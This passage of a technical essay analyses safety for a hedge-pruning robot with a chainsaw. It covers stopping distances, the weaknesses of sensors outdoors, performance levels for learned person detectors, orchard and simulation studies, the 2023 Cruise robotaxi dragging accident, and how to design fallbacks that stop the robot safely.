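| Walker | 1.6 m/s | 4.70 m | 5.45 m |
| Running child | 3.0 m/s | 6.80 m | 7.55 m |
| Cyclist | 6.0 m/s | 11.30 m | 12.05 m |

If foliage hides a walker until they are 4 m away, the driving robot detects them 1.45 m too late. Driving more slowly can shorten the required detection distance by at most 0.75 m, which is how far the robot itself travels, so even a parked robot needs 4.7 m. When the parked robot detects the walker, they are 1.7 m from the reach of the saw, after allowing for the error in position. They cover that distance in about 1.1 s, and the chain takes another 0.4 s to stop. Near such foliage, the chain must therefore be off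 before anybody appears.

The robot must therefore run the saw only while it can confirm that it has a clear view of all the ground within 5.45 m, and treat any hidden ground as occupied even if it detects nobody. This rule is hard for a hedge-pruning robot to meet, because it always has foliage in front of it. A barrier or another worker would have to protect people on the far side of the hedge, where the sensors cannot see.

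A better brake would relax the rule more than a better camera would. Hand-held chainsaws have a brake that stops the chain in a fraction of a second when the saw kicks back. If a similar brake cut the footpath robot's run-down to 0.2 s, the parked robot would need 3.42 m for a walker, which is less than the 4 m available.

A running child would still have to be at least 4.4 m away for the chain to stop in time. Without the brake, a child who runs out at 3 m/s from 4 m away comes within reach of the saw after 0.57 s. By then the power has been off for less than 0.1 s, and the chain is still moving at close to full speed.

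ISO 13855 does not cover a seven-year-old chasing a ball, because its method applies only to people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling. It also excludes objects that a machine throws out, such as a link from a broken chain. Its walking speed has a long record in practice, but that record comes from factories, where young children are rare. A council could therefore follow the standard exactly, set the limit at 5.45 m, and still have a limit that is too short for its path. The builders can put a higher speed into the formula, but they have to choose that speed themselves, and every increase makes the robot stop more often.

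Mower manufacturers already publish such distances. *Are Commercial Autonomous Mowers Safe?*, an article from the National Association of Landscape Professionals, an American trade body, quotes the head of the company behind the Nomad mower. He said the mower stops moving and shuts down its cutting deck when a person or animal comes within 5 m, and switches off entirely at 3 m. He also said its stereo cameras detect adults at 60 feet (18 m) and children at 45 feet (14 m). On an open lawn, those ranges leave plenty of time to stop, even for a running child. Whether 5 m is enough depends on how quickly the blades stop, which he did not specify.

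### What each sensor misses outdoors

No single sensor copes with everything on a footpath. The table gives the typical weaknesses of five kinds, although individual products differ.

| Sensor | Foliage | Rain | Person lying down | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | Leaves can trigger it | Little effect | Reacts only if it sits low enough | Reacts, but only on contact |
| Safety-rated laser scanner | Leaves block the beam | Drops cause false echoes | Misses anyone below its scanning plane | Misses a small child below the plane |
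| Camera with a learned detector | A half-hidden person looks unlike the training images | Water on the lens blurs the picture | The pose may be rare in the training images | Fills less of the image, so detection range is shorter |
| Radar | Passes through thin foliage, less well through dense or wet leaves | Works in most rain | The echo can merge with the ground's | Returns a weaker echo |
| Thermal camera | Leaves block body heat | Wet clothing and a wet lens weaken the contrast | Works if nothing covers the person | Works, at a shorter range |

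A bumper is the simplest of these and the least useful on a robot with a saw. One mower in the trade association's article, made by ECHO, slows to 0.2 mph when it detects an obstacle, touches it gently and goes round it, which is reasonable for a tree or a bench. The footpath robot can use a bumper to stop its wheels, but the chain reaches two metres beyond the base and would touch the person first.

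A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A safety-rated scanner sends a stop signal if anything enters a *protective field*, an area the builders define around the machine. SICK's *First robotic mower for large outdoor areas with intelligent sensor technology* (2021), a page from a sensor manufacturer, describes an outdoor scanner on a large Swiss mower. The field changes with the mower's speed and direction, and the software filters out weather disturbances. SICK claims that the mower runs with no risk of collisions but publishes no test results, and a scanner that scans only one plane cannot justify such a claim. The footpath robot could shrink its field from 5.45 m to 4.7 m when it stops driving, but no further while the chain runs.

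Scanners and radars can locate an object without recognising it. Greenzie, another company in the trade article, treats everything above the ground as an obstacle, whether a garden gnome, a child or a tree. A pruning robot can apply this rule on the path side, but on the hedge side it has to approach branches, so it still needs to tell them from people.

Several types of sensor have trouble detecting people who are lying down or crouching. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, reviews an orchard vehicle whose laser scanner pointed down at the ground ahead and flagged anything that stood out from it. Its builders tested it successfully with people standing upright, but Bell doubts it would work as well for someone who had fallen or bent down to tie a shoelace. Long grass also affected how well it detected small objects. An autonomous tractor in the same review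 had a forward scanner and a backup bumper, but it had blind spots beneath the forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear.

Adding sensors helps less with foliage, because leaves that hide a person from a camera generally hide them from a laser and a thermal camera too. Radar is the most likely exception. Bell cites roboticist Peter Corke's suggestion to use radar to detect objects through vegetation, but did not test it on the kiwifruit robot. Radar would have to distinguish the echo of a person behind a hedge from the echoes of the branches in front, which move in the wind.

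### What a safety rating covers

Unlike an ordinary scanner, a safety-rated one comes with evidence from its manufacturer about how it fails. The rating of a safety function covers the whole path from the sensor through the controller to the switch that cuts the power. The British standards body BSI (2023) explains that a failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but this counts as a safe failure.

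The standard ISO 13849 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the average rate of dangerous failures allowed at each level. The rate can be up to once in 10,000 hours at level a, but must be less than once in a million hours at level d and less than once in ten million at level e. If the footpath robot works 1,000 hours a year, a level d stopping function would fail dangerously less than once in a thousand years on average. A fleet of a thousand such robots could still have almost one dangerous failure a year.

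These rates suit parts that wear out or break, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers know how often such parts fail and can add a second one in parallel. But a learned detector can miss a person even when all its parts work. The best camera method on the kiwifruit robot missed 6% of the people it should have found. With ten encounters an hour, as in the earlier example, that rate would mean 0.6 misses an hour, about 600,000 times the upper limit for level d.

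The comparison is too harsh because a detector gets many images of each approaching person, although misses in those images aren't independent. Whatever made the software overlook the person in the first image, perhaps a dark coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there in the fifth. If misses were independent, a 6% chance of a miss per image would make the chance of five misses in a row less than one in a million. The actual rate of complete misses lies somewhere between those two figures and depends on how often the conditions that cause a miss persist from image to image.

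It is hard to assign any performance level to a learned detector. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper from a German research institute, finds that the standards hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software but offer little guidance on which models to use, how to limit their errors or how to measure whether they are safe. A more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when the institute wrote the paper. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how anyone can verify such software for safety-critical use. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, says this is partly because a deep-learning system is too complex to describe in full.

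The difficulty comes more from the learned software than from the camera, since ISO 13855 already covers protective devices that use stereo cameras to measure where objects are. One option is to keep the rated function simple and let the learned detector assist it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, lists redundancy, diversity and supervision with constraints among the possible measures. On the footpath robot, a rated scanner could stop the chain for anything on the path, and the detector could add stops but never cancel one. The area around the branch would remain a gap, because the scanner has to tolerate objects there. The woman who holds a branch away from her face has her forearm in that area, and only the learned software can tell it from wood.

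### Person detection on a kiwifruit robot

Bell worked on person detection for a robot that carries harvesting arms or pollen sprayers through New Zealand kiwifruit orchards. The machine weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and has a top speed of 3 m/s. It can crush someone, though it has no saw. It works in the same conditions as a pruning robot, under a canopy, among hanging branches and weeds up to 0.8 m high. Bell and colleagues concluded that safety systems built to the standards for driverless factory vehicles could not cope with the variability of an orchard, so they used the general method of ISO 13849 instead.

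This method rates much the same factors that Belzile and colleagues rated for their construction robot. Bell rated severity and exposure high for both research and commercial use. During the research project, the required level was d, because the machine was fairly slow and the orchard offered several ways out, which gave people a fair chance of avoiding a collision. In commercial use, untrained people might come closer out of curiosity without knowing how the machine behaves, so the required level rose to e. By the same reasoning, the footpath robot's stopping function would need level e.

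Bell tried several methods of detecting people with *lidar* (a laser sensor that scans in several planes) and ordinary cameras. The project already had its large machine, so it could not lower the risk by using a smaller, lighter and slower one. Bell recommends considering smaller robots in future.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar looks for the reflective strips on safety vests | 863 sightings, 1 to 8 m away | Found everyone within 4 m, fewer beyond |
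| Neural network sorts objects in lidar data into people and other things | Labelled lidar objects | 95.4% correct in the best version |
| Neural network outlines people in lidar distance data | 719 people | Found 89% |
| Same, with the strength of the reflection added | 724 people | Found 83% |
| Neural network sorts whole camera images by whether a person is in the way | Labelled images, then an orchard | 99.4% correct on the images, poor in the orchard |
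| Neural network outlines people in camera images | 285 people | Found 94% |
| Software checks whether a person's outline overlaps the drivable ground | 215 people on that ground | Found 93% |

The vest detector was the most reliable method and also one of the simplest. Only reflective materials produce the lidar's highest readings, so the software looked for readings above a threshold and checked how far away they were. People walked up to the robot in vests or threw vests in front of it, and the robot made an emergency stop in all 50 attempts. In more than 20,000 lidar frames from the orchard, nothing else set off the detector.

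The laser beams spread out with distance, so beyond a certain range a strip 5 cm wide can fall between two of them. For beams 0.8 degrees apart, Bell calculated that detection is guaranteed up to about 3.6 m, which agrees well with the test results. Bell considers this more than sufficient because the robot can stop within 1.4 m when moving at 1.4 m/s.

That comparison leaves out the person's own movement, which ISO 13855 includes. With even braking, stopping over that distance takes one to two seconds, depending on how much of the time is reaction, and a walker covers 1.6 to 3.2 m in that time. The total distance needed is then 3.0 to 4.6 m, so the guaranteed range may not be enough. At the top speed of 3 m/s, the stopping distance alone would be 3.0 to 6.4 m if the reaction time and braking force stayed the same.

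A more basic limitation of the vest detector is that a council can hardly require everyone on a footpath to wear a vest, as a grower can in an orchard. The methods that work on ordinary clothing did worse. The lidar networks had little data to work with, since the median person in the test data consisted of 51 points. From a single frame, the person who labelled the data by hand could recognise people almost perfectly at 1 m but hardly ever at 10 m. Adding the strength of the reflection cut the network's false alarms from 101 to 11 but increased the number of people it missed from 77 to 126. That is a bad trade for a robot with a saw, unless the false alarms would otherwise be so frequent that the crew would switch the system off.

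Of the 101 false alarms, 94% came from a single rubbish bin, an object that did not appear in the training data. These errors made the robot more cautious, but the whole-image method made the more dangerous error of missing people. It was 99.4% correct on test images, yet in an orchard it made only 2 detections in 300 images that showed a person away from the robot's path. The test score did not predict this failure, even though a person standing to one side was one of the three classes the network had learned. Bell suspected that people in such images were too small, or that the training images did not match conditions on the day.

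Another attempt used street scenes because large collections with labelled pedestrians already existed. A network trained on 510 of these pictures mistook kiwifruit trunks for people. Bell added orchard pictures without people to teach it what trunks look like. The false alarms on trunks seemed to disappear, but the network then missed many real people. Bell thinks the network may have learned that orchards do not contain people. The footpath robot's builders could make the same mistake if they trained it on thousands of hedge pictures without people.

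Since no method was good enough alone, Bell proposed combining them. The lidar and the cameras would have separate processors and different kinds of software, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both. The simplest checks, for reflective vests and for any object inside a set volume, would run on basic microcontrollers. A safety controller rated at level e would compare the results and trigger the stops. For example, the robot could stop if another method found a person within 4 m but the vest detector found no vest, since that person would be breaking the rules.

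The design is sensible, but Bell tested the detectors one by one and gives no miss rate for the combination. The controller's rating does not cover the detectors that feed it. Combining detectors helps only where they miss different people. Bell saw leaves cover a camera, and glare and water spoil its images. A lidar can make up for glare, but it may be little better than a camera at detecting a person behind a leafy branch.

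### Simulated mowing and a strawberry field

Mayoral Baños, From and Cielniak (2023) later tried to measure, entirely in simulation, how much detection helps a cutting machine. In *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications*, they programmed a virtual mower to cut four rows of grass in a 10 by 10 metre field, where two simulated people wandered at random and did not try to avoid it. They ran the mower twenty times without any safety function and twenty times with each of four safety functions, one of which combined the robot's distance to people with a camera-based estimate of the risk.

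The combination reduced collisions from 55 to 19 but lengthened the average run from 160 to 222 seconds. A simpler function that reacted only to distance took 477 seconds, about three times as long as no protection. The conditions were deliberately harsh, so the remaining collisions do not predict an accident rate. The study counted a collision only if it happened in front of the mower while the mower was moving faster than 0.1 m/s. This is reasonable for a vehicle, but it would leave out a person who walked into a parked mower with its blades still turning. The simulated people also kept moving, although the list of hazards included people lying on the grass.

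In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculated the risk instead of counting collisions. Their robot drives along rows of strawberry plants at night and treats them for mildew with ultraviolet light, which harms human eyes. An earlier hazard analysis found that the risk is greatest at the end of a row, when the robot crosses to the next one and a worker approaches from the side. The robot may then not detect the worker until the two are less than 3.6 m apart.

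The model divides the surroundings into three zones. Beyond 7 m a person is safe, between 3 and 7 m they may be approaching, and within 3 m the model counts them as injured. At each time step, the person, the robot and the detection system move between a few states with fixed probabilities. For example, a person who knows about the danger has a 30% chance of continuing from the middle zone into the inner one, while a determined visitor always does. The robot pauses if it detects anyone outside the inner zone. A program called a model checker then examines all possible sequences and calculates the probability that a person is in the inner zone while the robot is changing rows.

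| Detection system | Chance of detection beyond 7 m | Chance of detection at 3 to 7 m | Reported risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | 10 times |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | 100 times |

The calculated probability of injury was above 0.1 without detection and still above 0.01 with the normal system. Adam and colleagues equate the two reductions with the first and second safety integrity levels, a scale similar to the performance levels. Making people more aware of the danger also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level by itself. This suggests that a footpath needs more protection than warning signs alone, although the probabilities that people will heed a warning are also assumptions.

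The detection rates in the table are also assumptions, and they largely determine the result. A single look with a 1% chance of a miss would give a 100-fold reduction. A designer can use the model to work out how good a detector has to be, but not whether such a detector exists. The model also leaves out walking speeds and stopping times, so it treats a pause as immediate protection. That may be close enough for a lamp, which goes dark when the power goes off. For a saw chain, the model would need another state in which the robot has detected the person and reacted correctly but can still injure them.

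Bell's best camera method detected 94% of people in an orchard, which falls between the normal and the high-performance system. Even at the 99% detection rate used in the model, the robot would miss one person in 100 at each look. With the invented figures for the footpath robot, most of the danger comes from ordinary encounters with people, which were on the builders' list from the start. That remains true until repeated looks or a second kind of sensor reduce misses to well below one in 10,000 encounters.

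## Fallback plans, and when stopping is not safe

The stopping distances above are based on the assumption that a person is safe once the chain and wheels have stopped. This is usually true, but if the robot is holding up a half-cut branch or standing on a wet slope, stopping in place can injure the person nearby.

### How a fallback is built

Each fallback specifies a trigger (such as a person coming near), an action, and the safe state the action should lead to. All three depend on assumptions, as the table shows for four possible fallbacks on the footpath robot. The values are illustrative.

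| Trigger | Action | Intended safe state | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person within 5.45 m | Cut power to the saw, brake the wheels, hold the arm | Chain, arm and base all still | Nothing falls or tips over when the robot freezes |
| Sudden rise in the saw motor's current | Stop the chain and pull the bar back out | Saw clear of the branch | The bar is stuck in wood |
| Tilt above 15 degrees | Stop driving and lower the arm | Robot stable on its wheels | Nobody is under the arm, and the ground holds |
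| Mud on a camera | Stop the chain, fold the arm, wait for the crew | Folded robot beside the path | The space around the arm is clear |

When mud covers the camera, the robot's fallback is to fold its arm, but this moves the saw through space that the robot can no longer check. Holding still would need less information, but it would leave the saw hanging over the path until the crew arrived.

A safe state can also be temporary. If motors hold up the arm and the branch it is gripping, the robot is safe only while the battery lasts, unless the joints lock and the gripper stays shut without power.

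Developers write or train a fallback in advance, so it can fail like any other part of the robot's control software. A rise in motor current may mean that wood has pinched the bar or that the chain has caught a dog lead or a sleeve. The reading is the same in either case, and pulling back would drag whatever the chain had caught. A robot with several fallbacks also has to choose among them. A fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model can each pick the fallback for a different situation, as a driverless taxi did in San Francisco in 2023.

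### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran the taxi without a driver on board. After the accident, it commissioned one report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) used both to reconstruct the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The Exponent report is heavily redacted in places, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

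Shortly before 9:30 that evening, the empty taxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light changed and both cars pulled away. A woman then started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crossing. The taxi is doing about 9 km/h and accelerating towards it. |
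| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi is now doing about 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h without having braked. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software sends steering and braking commands. |
| 0 s | The taxi's front bumper hits her at about 30 km/h. The software registers a side impact. |
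| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over and drags her along, at up to 12 km/h. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded mode, and it gradually slows. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on. |

She survived with serious injuries. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was harm from a system that worked as designed, the kind that ISO 21448 deals with.

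The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before losing track of her. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it finally braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead. In its public summary of the findings, Cruise says the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's calculation that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

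The taxi chose the wrong fallback because its software misdiagnosed the impact. The software worked out the point of contact from what it had tracked just before, and at such close range the taxi's own body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The report describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed put, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

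The script therefore included the right response, but the software selected another one, which supports the broad version of the claim about situations outside the script. The events leading up to the impact come closer to the narrow version. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. But a general rule to stay put after hitting anything unidentified would have prevented the dragging, even if the builders had not foreseen a woman being thrown across from the next lane.

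The taxi stopped dragging the woman early because its software made a second wrong diagnosis. According to Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the taxi could have moved as much as 100 feet (30 m). One of its wheels was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. Her legs were visible in a side camera the whole time, but the software never classified them.

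Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than 5 million miles by then, according to Luu, so the estimate implies 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions over that distance. One accident cannot refute the estimate, but it shows that an event that is rare per mile can still happen early in a fleet's life.

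Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed its own investigation fifteen months after the accident. Cruise had ceased business operations by then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

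### Why "minimal risk" can mislead

The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term suggests more safety than its definition requires. SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk does not have to be the lowest available, and the document states that safety is outside its scope. The edge of the road is a good place to stop for most breakdowns, but with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous.

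Koopman argues that after a collision, a driverless car should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath. It should also wait briefly for its remote staff to connect. In one collision, remote staff connected to a driverless taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving again because its software had waited only a twentieth of a second.

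Staying put can also cause harm. Cruise's stranded taxis had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged the design that moved off so quickly. NHTSA had also been investigating since December 2022 whether Cruise cars braked too hard or became immobilised in traffic (*ODI Resume*, 2024). The software therefore had to choose between staying put, which could obstruct an ambulance, and moving off, which could drag a pedestrian, and that choice depended on diagnosing a collision from poor data.

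### From the taxi to the saw

A pruning robot's sensors will often have their worst view of the spot where the bar touches something, because the saw, the arm and the leaves hide it. Moving again after an unexpected contact is also as risky for an arm as for a car. The footpath robot can follow Koopman's advice because it has no traffic behind it and seldom has a good reason to move away quickly.

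Cruise's remedy is not enough for a saw, however. A car on a level road does little further harm once its wheels stop, but a saw's chain keeps cutting while the robot stands still. The fallback has to cut power to the saw first and treat the robot as dangerous until the chain has stopped. Stopping a car also leaves its surroundings much as they were, whereas a branch that the robot has partly cut may fall while the robot waits.

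### Stopping before, during and after a cut

Suppose the footpath robot is parked and a walker appears at four different moments in its work. The best response differs each time. The numbers are again illustrative.

If the robot has to stop before the cut, with the bar in the air beside the branch, it should turn off the saw and hold the arm still. Withdrawing at once would swing the bar around during the second in which the chain is still moving. The robot can fold the arm once the chain has stopped and it has located the walker. It should not stay there too long, because a motionless bar at head height can injure a cyclist who doesn't see it at dusk, and a robot that blocks the path may force people into the road.

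During a cut, the weight of a branch can close the wood on the bar and jam it. The robot should then stop the chain, lock the arm and not pull. The jammed bar may be supporting part of the branch, so a hard pull could bring the branch down or free the bar so suddenly that the arm swings towards the path. The robot should not run the chain to clear the jam while anyone is nearby. The main danger is that the robot mistakes a caught sleeve for jammed wood. The locked arm would then hold the person beside the saw, though that is still better than dragging them. Locking the arm can also be the wrong choice in wind, because a swaying branch can tip the robot over by levering against the jammed bar.

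If a walker approaches when the robot has half severed a branch, finishing the cut is sometimes the safest response. If the gripper has the branch and can bear its full weight, the robot should stop the chain and keep hold. If the gripper has slipped or cannot bear the weight, stopping leaves the branch hanging by a strip of wood that may tear at any time. Finishing the cut avoids this, but only if there is enough time to bring the branch down before the walker gets there.

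If the rest of the cut takes 1.5 s, the saw stays dangerous for 3.0 s, including 0.5 s to detect the walker and 1.0 s for the chain to run down. The walker covers 4.8 m in that time. Adding the 0.3 m position error and the 2.0 m reach of the arm gives 7.1 m.

| Person approaching | Distance needed to stop at once | Distance needed to finish the cut first |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.6 m/s | 4.7 m | 7.1 m |
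| Running child, 3.0 m/s | 6.8 m | 11.3 m |
| Cyclist, 6.0 m/s | 11.3 m | 20.3 m |

If the walker first appears 6 m away, the robot has time to stop the chain but not to finish the cut, so it has to stop, sound a warning and leave the branch hanging. Finishing the cut when the walker is further away can also go wrong. The walker may break into a run, rotten wood may give way early, or the branch may be longer than the arm and come down outside the two metres allowed for in the calculation.

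The robot could avoid the dilemma by not starting a cut that it might be unable to finish. If a whole cut takes 4 s, the saw is dangerous for up to 5.5 s after the last clear image, so the robot would have to see 11.1 m of empty path before it began. That is more than twice the distance it needs for a plain stop, and it will seldom be able to see that far when cutting a hedge on a bend.

On a slope, the robot may already be in trouble because of how it stopped. Suppose it was driving down a 10-degree slope at 1.0 m/s when the walker appeared, and it braked to a standstill in the usual 0.5 s. For its wheels to grip, the coefficient of friction between them and the ground must be at least

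(g sin θ + a) / (g cos θ)

where g is gravity (9.8 m/s²), θ the slope and a the deceleration, here 2 m/s². The result is 0.38, which wet leaves may not provide, and the robot would then slide towards the walker. If the wheels do grip, braking tilts the load as much as standing on a 21-degree slope would, so a robot with a branch held out in front may tip forward.

Braking over one second lowers the required friction coefficient to 0.28 and lengthens the required detection distance only from 5.45 to 5.70 m, because the saw chain takes that long to stop anyway. So the robot should cut power to the saw immediately and brake the wheels gently. Once it has stopped, it should hold still. Pulling the arm in would improve the robot's balance, but only if the arm does not swing over the downhill side or hit the walker on the way. If the ground is giving way, the robot should instead set the branch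 down on the side away from the path.

### A drone above a path

A drone with a saw can stop the chain in flight, but it can't safely stop its rotors. If the motors cut out 6 m up, it hits the ground after 1.1 s at nearly 11 m/s, which gives a person underneath almost no time to move. The closest it can come to stopping is hovering, which it can do only until its battery runs out.

A reasonable fallback would be for the drone to stop the saw, back away from the tree, and land at a place the crew checked before take-off. Each step can become impossible. If the branch has pinched the saw's bar, the drone cannot back away, and dropping the saw to free itself would endanger the people below. If the drone is carrying the cut branch, the extra weight shortens its flight time.

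Two triggers can also require opposite actions. For example, a drone with a low battery must descend, but it must not do so while a person is below it. The builders have to decide in advance which trigger takes priority, although neither choice is safe once both conditions hold. They can make the conflict rarer by starting the return flight while plenty of charge remains and by keeping people out of the area below from before the cut begins.

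### Predicting whether a stop will work

Walking robots have a similar problem, since a humanoid that loses power falls over. Its emergency stop is a controlled movement into a stable stance, and this does not work from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a runtime monitor to predict when it would. They define the quantity to predict as

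V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x reaches the stable stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or violated joint limit on the way

The monitor classifies a state as stoppable if its estimate of V(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the monitor can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state where stopping would fail.

The team recorded a robot at work, loaded single moments from the recording into a simulator, ran the emergency stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They used a simulator because they could not let a real robot fall thousands of times to collect examples. They trained a neural network on the results. They then looked for the kinds of moment it predicted badly, sampled more moments like those and trained it again.

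The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. The emergency stop failed from about 28% of moments sampled evenly over the simulated task. Most failures came during picking and placing, and typically the upper body hit something while the feet stayed still. The stop always moved the robot into the same minimal risk condition, an upright stance with its arms in a fixed position, regardless of its surroundings.

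| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, evenly sampled training data (7,212 states) | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, targeted training data (7,339 states) | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Five new runs on the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

Targeted sampling clearly improved the recognition of dangerous states for the same amount of data. On the real robot, the monitor still missed about one unstoppable state in 17 and raised a false alarm in 30% of the stoppable ones. These states were recorded on the real machine, but the outcomes of the stops came from the simulator.

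The monitor's accuracy also depended on the floor's friction. In simulations with more friction than it had trained on, it detected only 74.7% of unstoppable states, down from 88.8%, because the feet gripped and the robot tripped over them. The footpath robot has the opposite problem on wet leaves, where there is too little friction, so a monitor for outdoor stops would need a measure of how slippery the ground is.

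Sun and colleagues suggest that their monitor can meet the requirements of safety integrity level 2, because with a stricter threshold it recognizes more than 99% of unstoppable states. At that threshold, it also rejects 38% of stoppable states. The claim goes too far, because a safety rating has to cover hardware faults and real conditions of use, and the 99% figure comes from simulated states for a single task.

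The approach would still suit a pruning robot, whose hardest moments also come when its arm is touching something. But a simulator would have to reproduce how wood bends, splits and jams the saw's bar. The monitor's early warning would also help less, because a robot cannot cut through a branch without leaving it partly cut for a time.

### Fallbacks in a fixed order

A robot can also try several fallbacks in turn. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), from a Chinese robotics company, proposes a fixed order for when every action the robot is considering breaks a safety rule. The robot first stops safely, then tries to reverse to the last position where it had a permissible action, then searches for a new plan with more options, and finally asks a human to take over.

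The stop comes first because it is designed to be always available. Engineers verify in advance that the robot can stop safely in every state in which it is meant to operate. During work, a fixed set of checks, which the paper calls a shield, also rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop safely. A learned model ranks the actions that pass, but it cannot override the shield's rejections.

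Zhong and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks, with 600 trials per version. Without protection, the robot collided in 18% of trials. The shield alone reduced this to 4%, and adding the learned ranking brought it to 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance at that sample size. The ranking did raise task success from 55% to 62%. The robot used the series of fallbacks in 8% of cases. The team has not yet run the system on a real robot.

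Taken literally, the first step always succeeds, so the other three would never be needed as fallbacks. They presumably serve to get the robot working again after it has stopped. The second step deserves a closer look because it moves the robot after a stop, as the taxi's pullover did. If a saw is in a branch, its way back out may also have closed.

The guarantee that a stop is available depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues say that it does not cover blind spots, loads missing from the model or obstacles that bend. A pruning robot encounters all three in ordinary work, because leaves hide people from it, a branch changes the load on the arm as the cut deepens, and the hedge bends. They also exclude cases where a person moves into the arm's path after the check, which is common on a footpath.

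Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that "stopping is not always safe," even as a last resort. They note that a robot that brakes hard may spill a hot drink, one that lets go may drop its load on someone, and one that freezes may lose its balance. They also warn that an abrupt stop can protect the robot's arm but leave a snagged cord under tension. A saw bar jammed in a bent branch poses a similar problem.

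The position paper about household robots reports no experiments of its own, but it cites a measured case. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the stop took 0.87 s and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A person walking covers about 22 cm in the extra 0.14 s. That delay is minor if the robot knows what it is carrying and has 22 cm of extra clearance.

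The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Zhong and colleagues promise a safe stop only while their model is accurate, and Tsai and colleagues describe what happens when a new load or a crowded space makes the model wrong. How often this happens in ordinary pruning matters for a saw, but neither paper provides data on it.

### The case for a simple stop

An elaborate fallback is not better than a simple stop by default, because a simple stop needs little information, does the same thing each time, and is fast. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the fixed checks took 14 milliseconds, while a full decision with the learned ranking typically took 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. A person walks 2 cm in 14 milliseconds and 94 cm in 590 milliseconds.

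If a robot has only one response, people can learn what it will do and engineers can test it thoroughly. Suppose they test the footpath robot's stop at four stages of a cut, on three slopes, with and without a branch in the gripper. That makes 24 conditions. With four fallbacks, there are 96 combinations of condition and response, and the engineers also have to test whether the robot picks the right fallback, which the Cruise taxi failed to do.

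Software that chooses among several fallbacks is worth having only if it chooses wrongly less often than a plain stop is wrong, or if its mistakes are milder. Suppose a plain stop is the wrong response to one in every 200 triggers, and software with four fallbacks picks a wrong one for one in every 50. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the robot with the plain stop causes a quarter as much harm. A pruning robot whose only clue is the saw motor's current is unlikely to meet that standard.

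Builders can also design the machine so that simply stopping is safe more often. Joint brakes that lock without power keep a heavy arm from sagging, and a gripper that springs shut keeps hold of the branch when the battery fails. If the robot supports each branch before cutting and removes long ones in short pieces, less weight hangs from a half-finished cut. These measures work whether or not the robot has identified the cause of the stop. They don't help a drone, which has to keep flying, or a person whose sleeve is already caught in the chain.

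## How a robot can notice that a situation is unfamiliar

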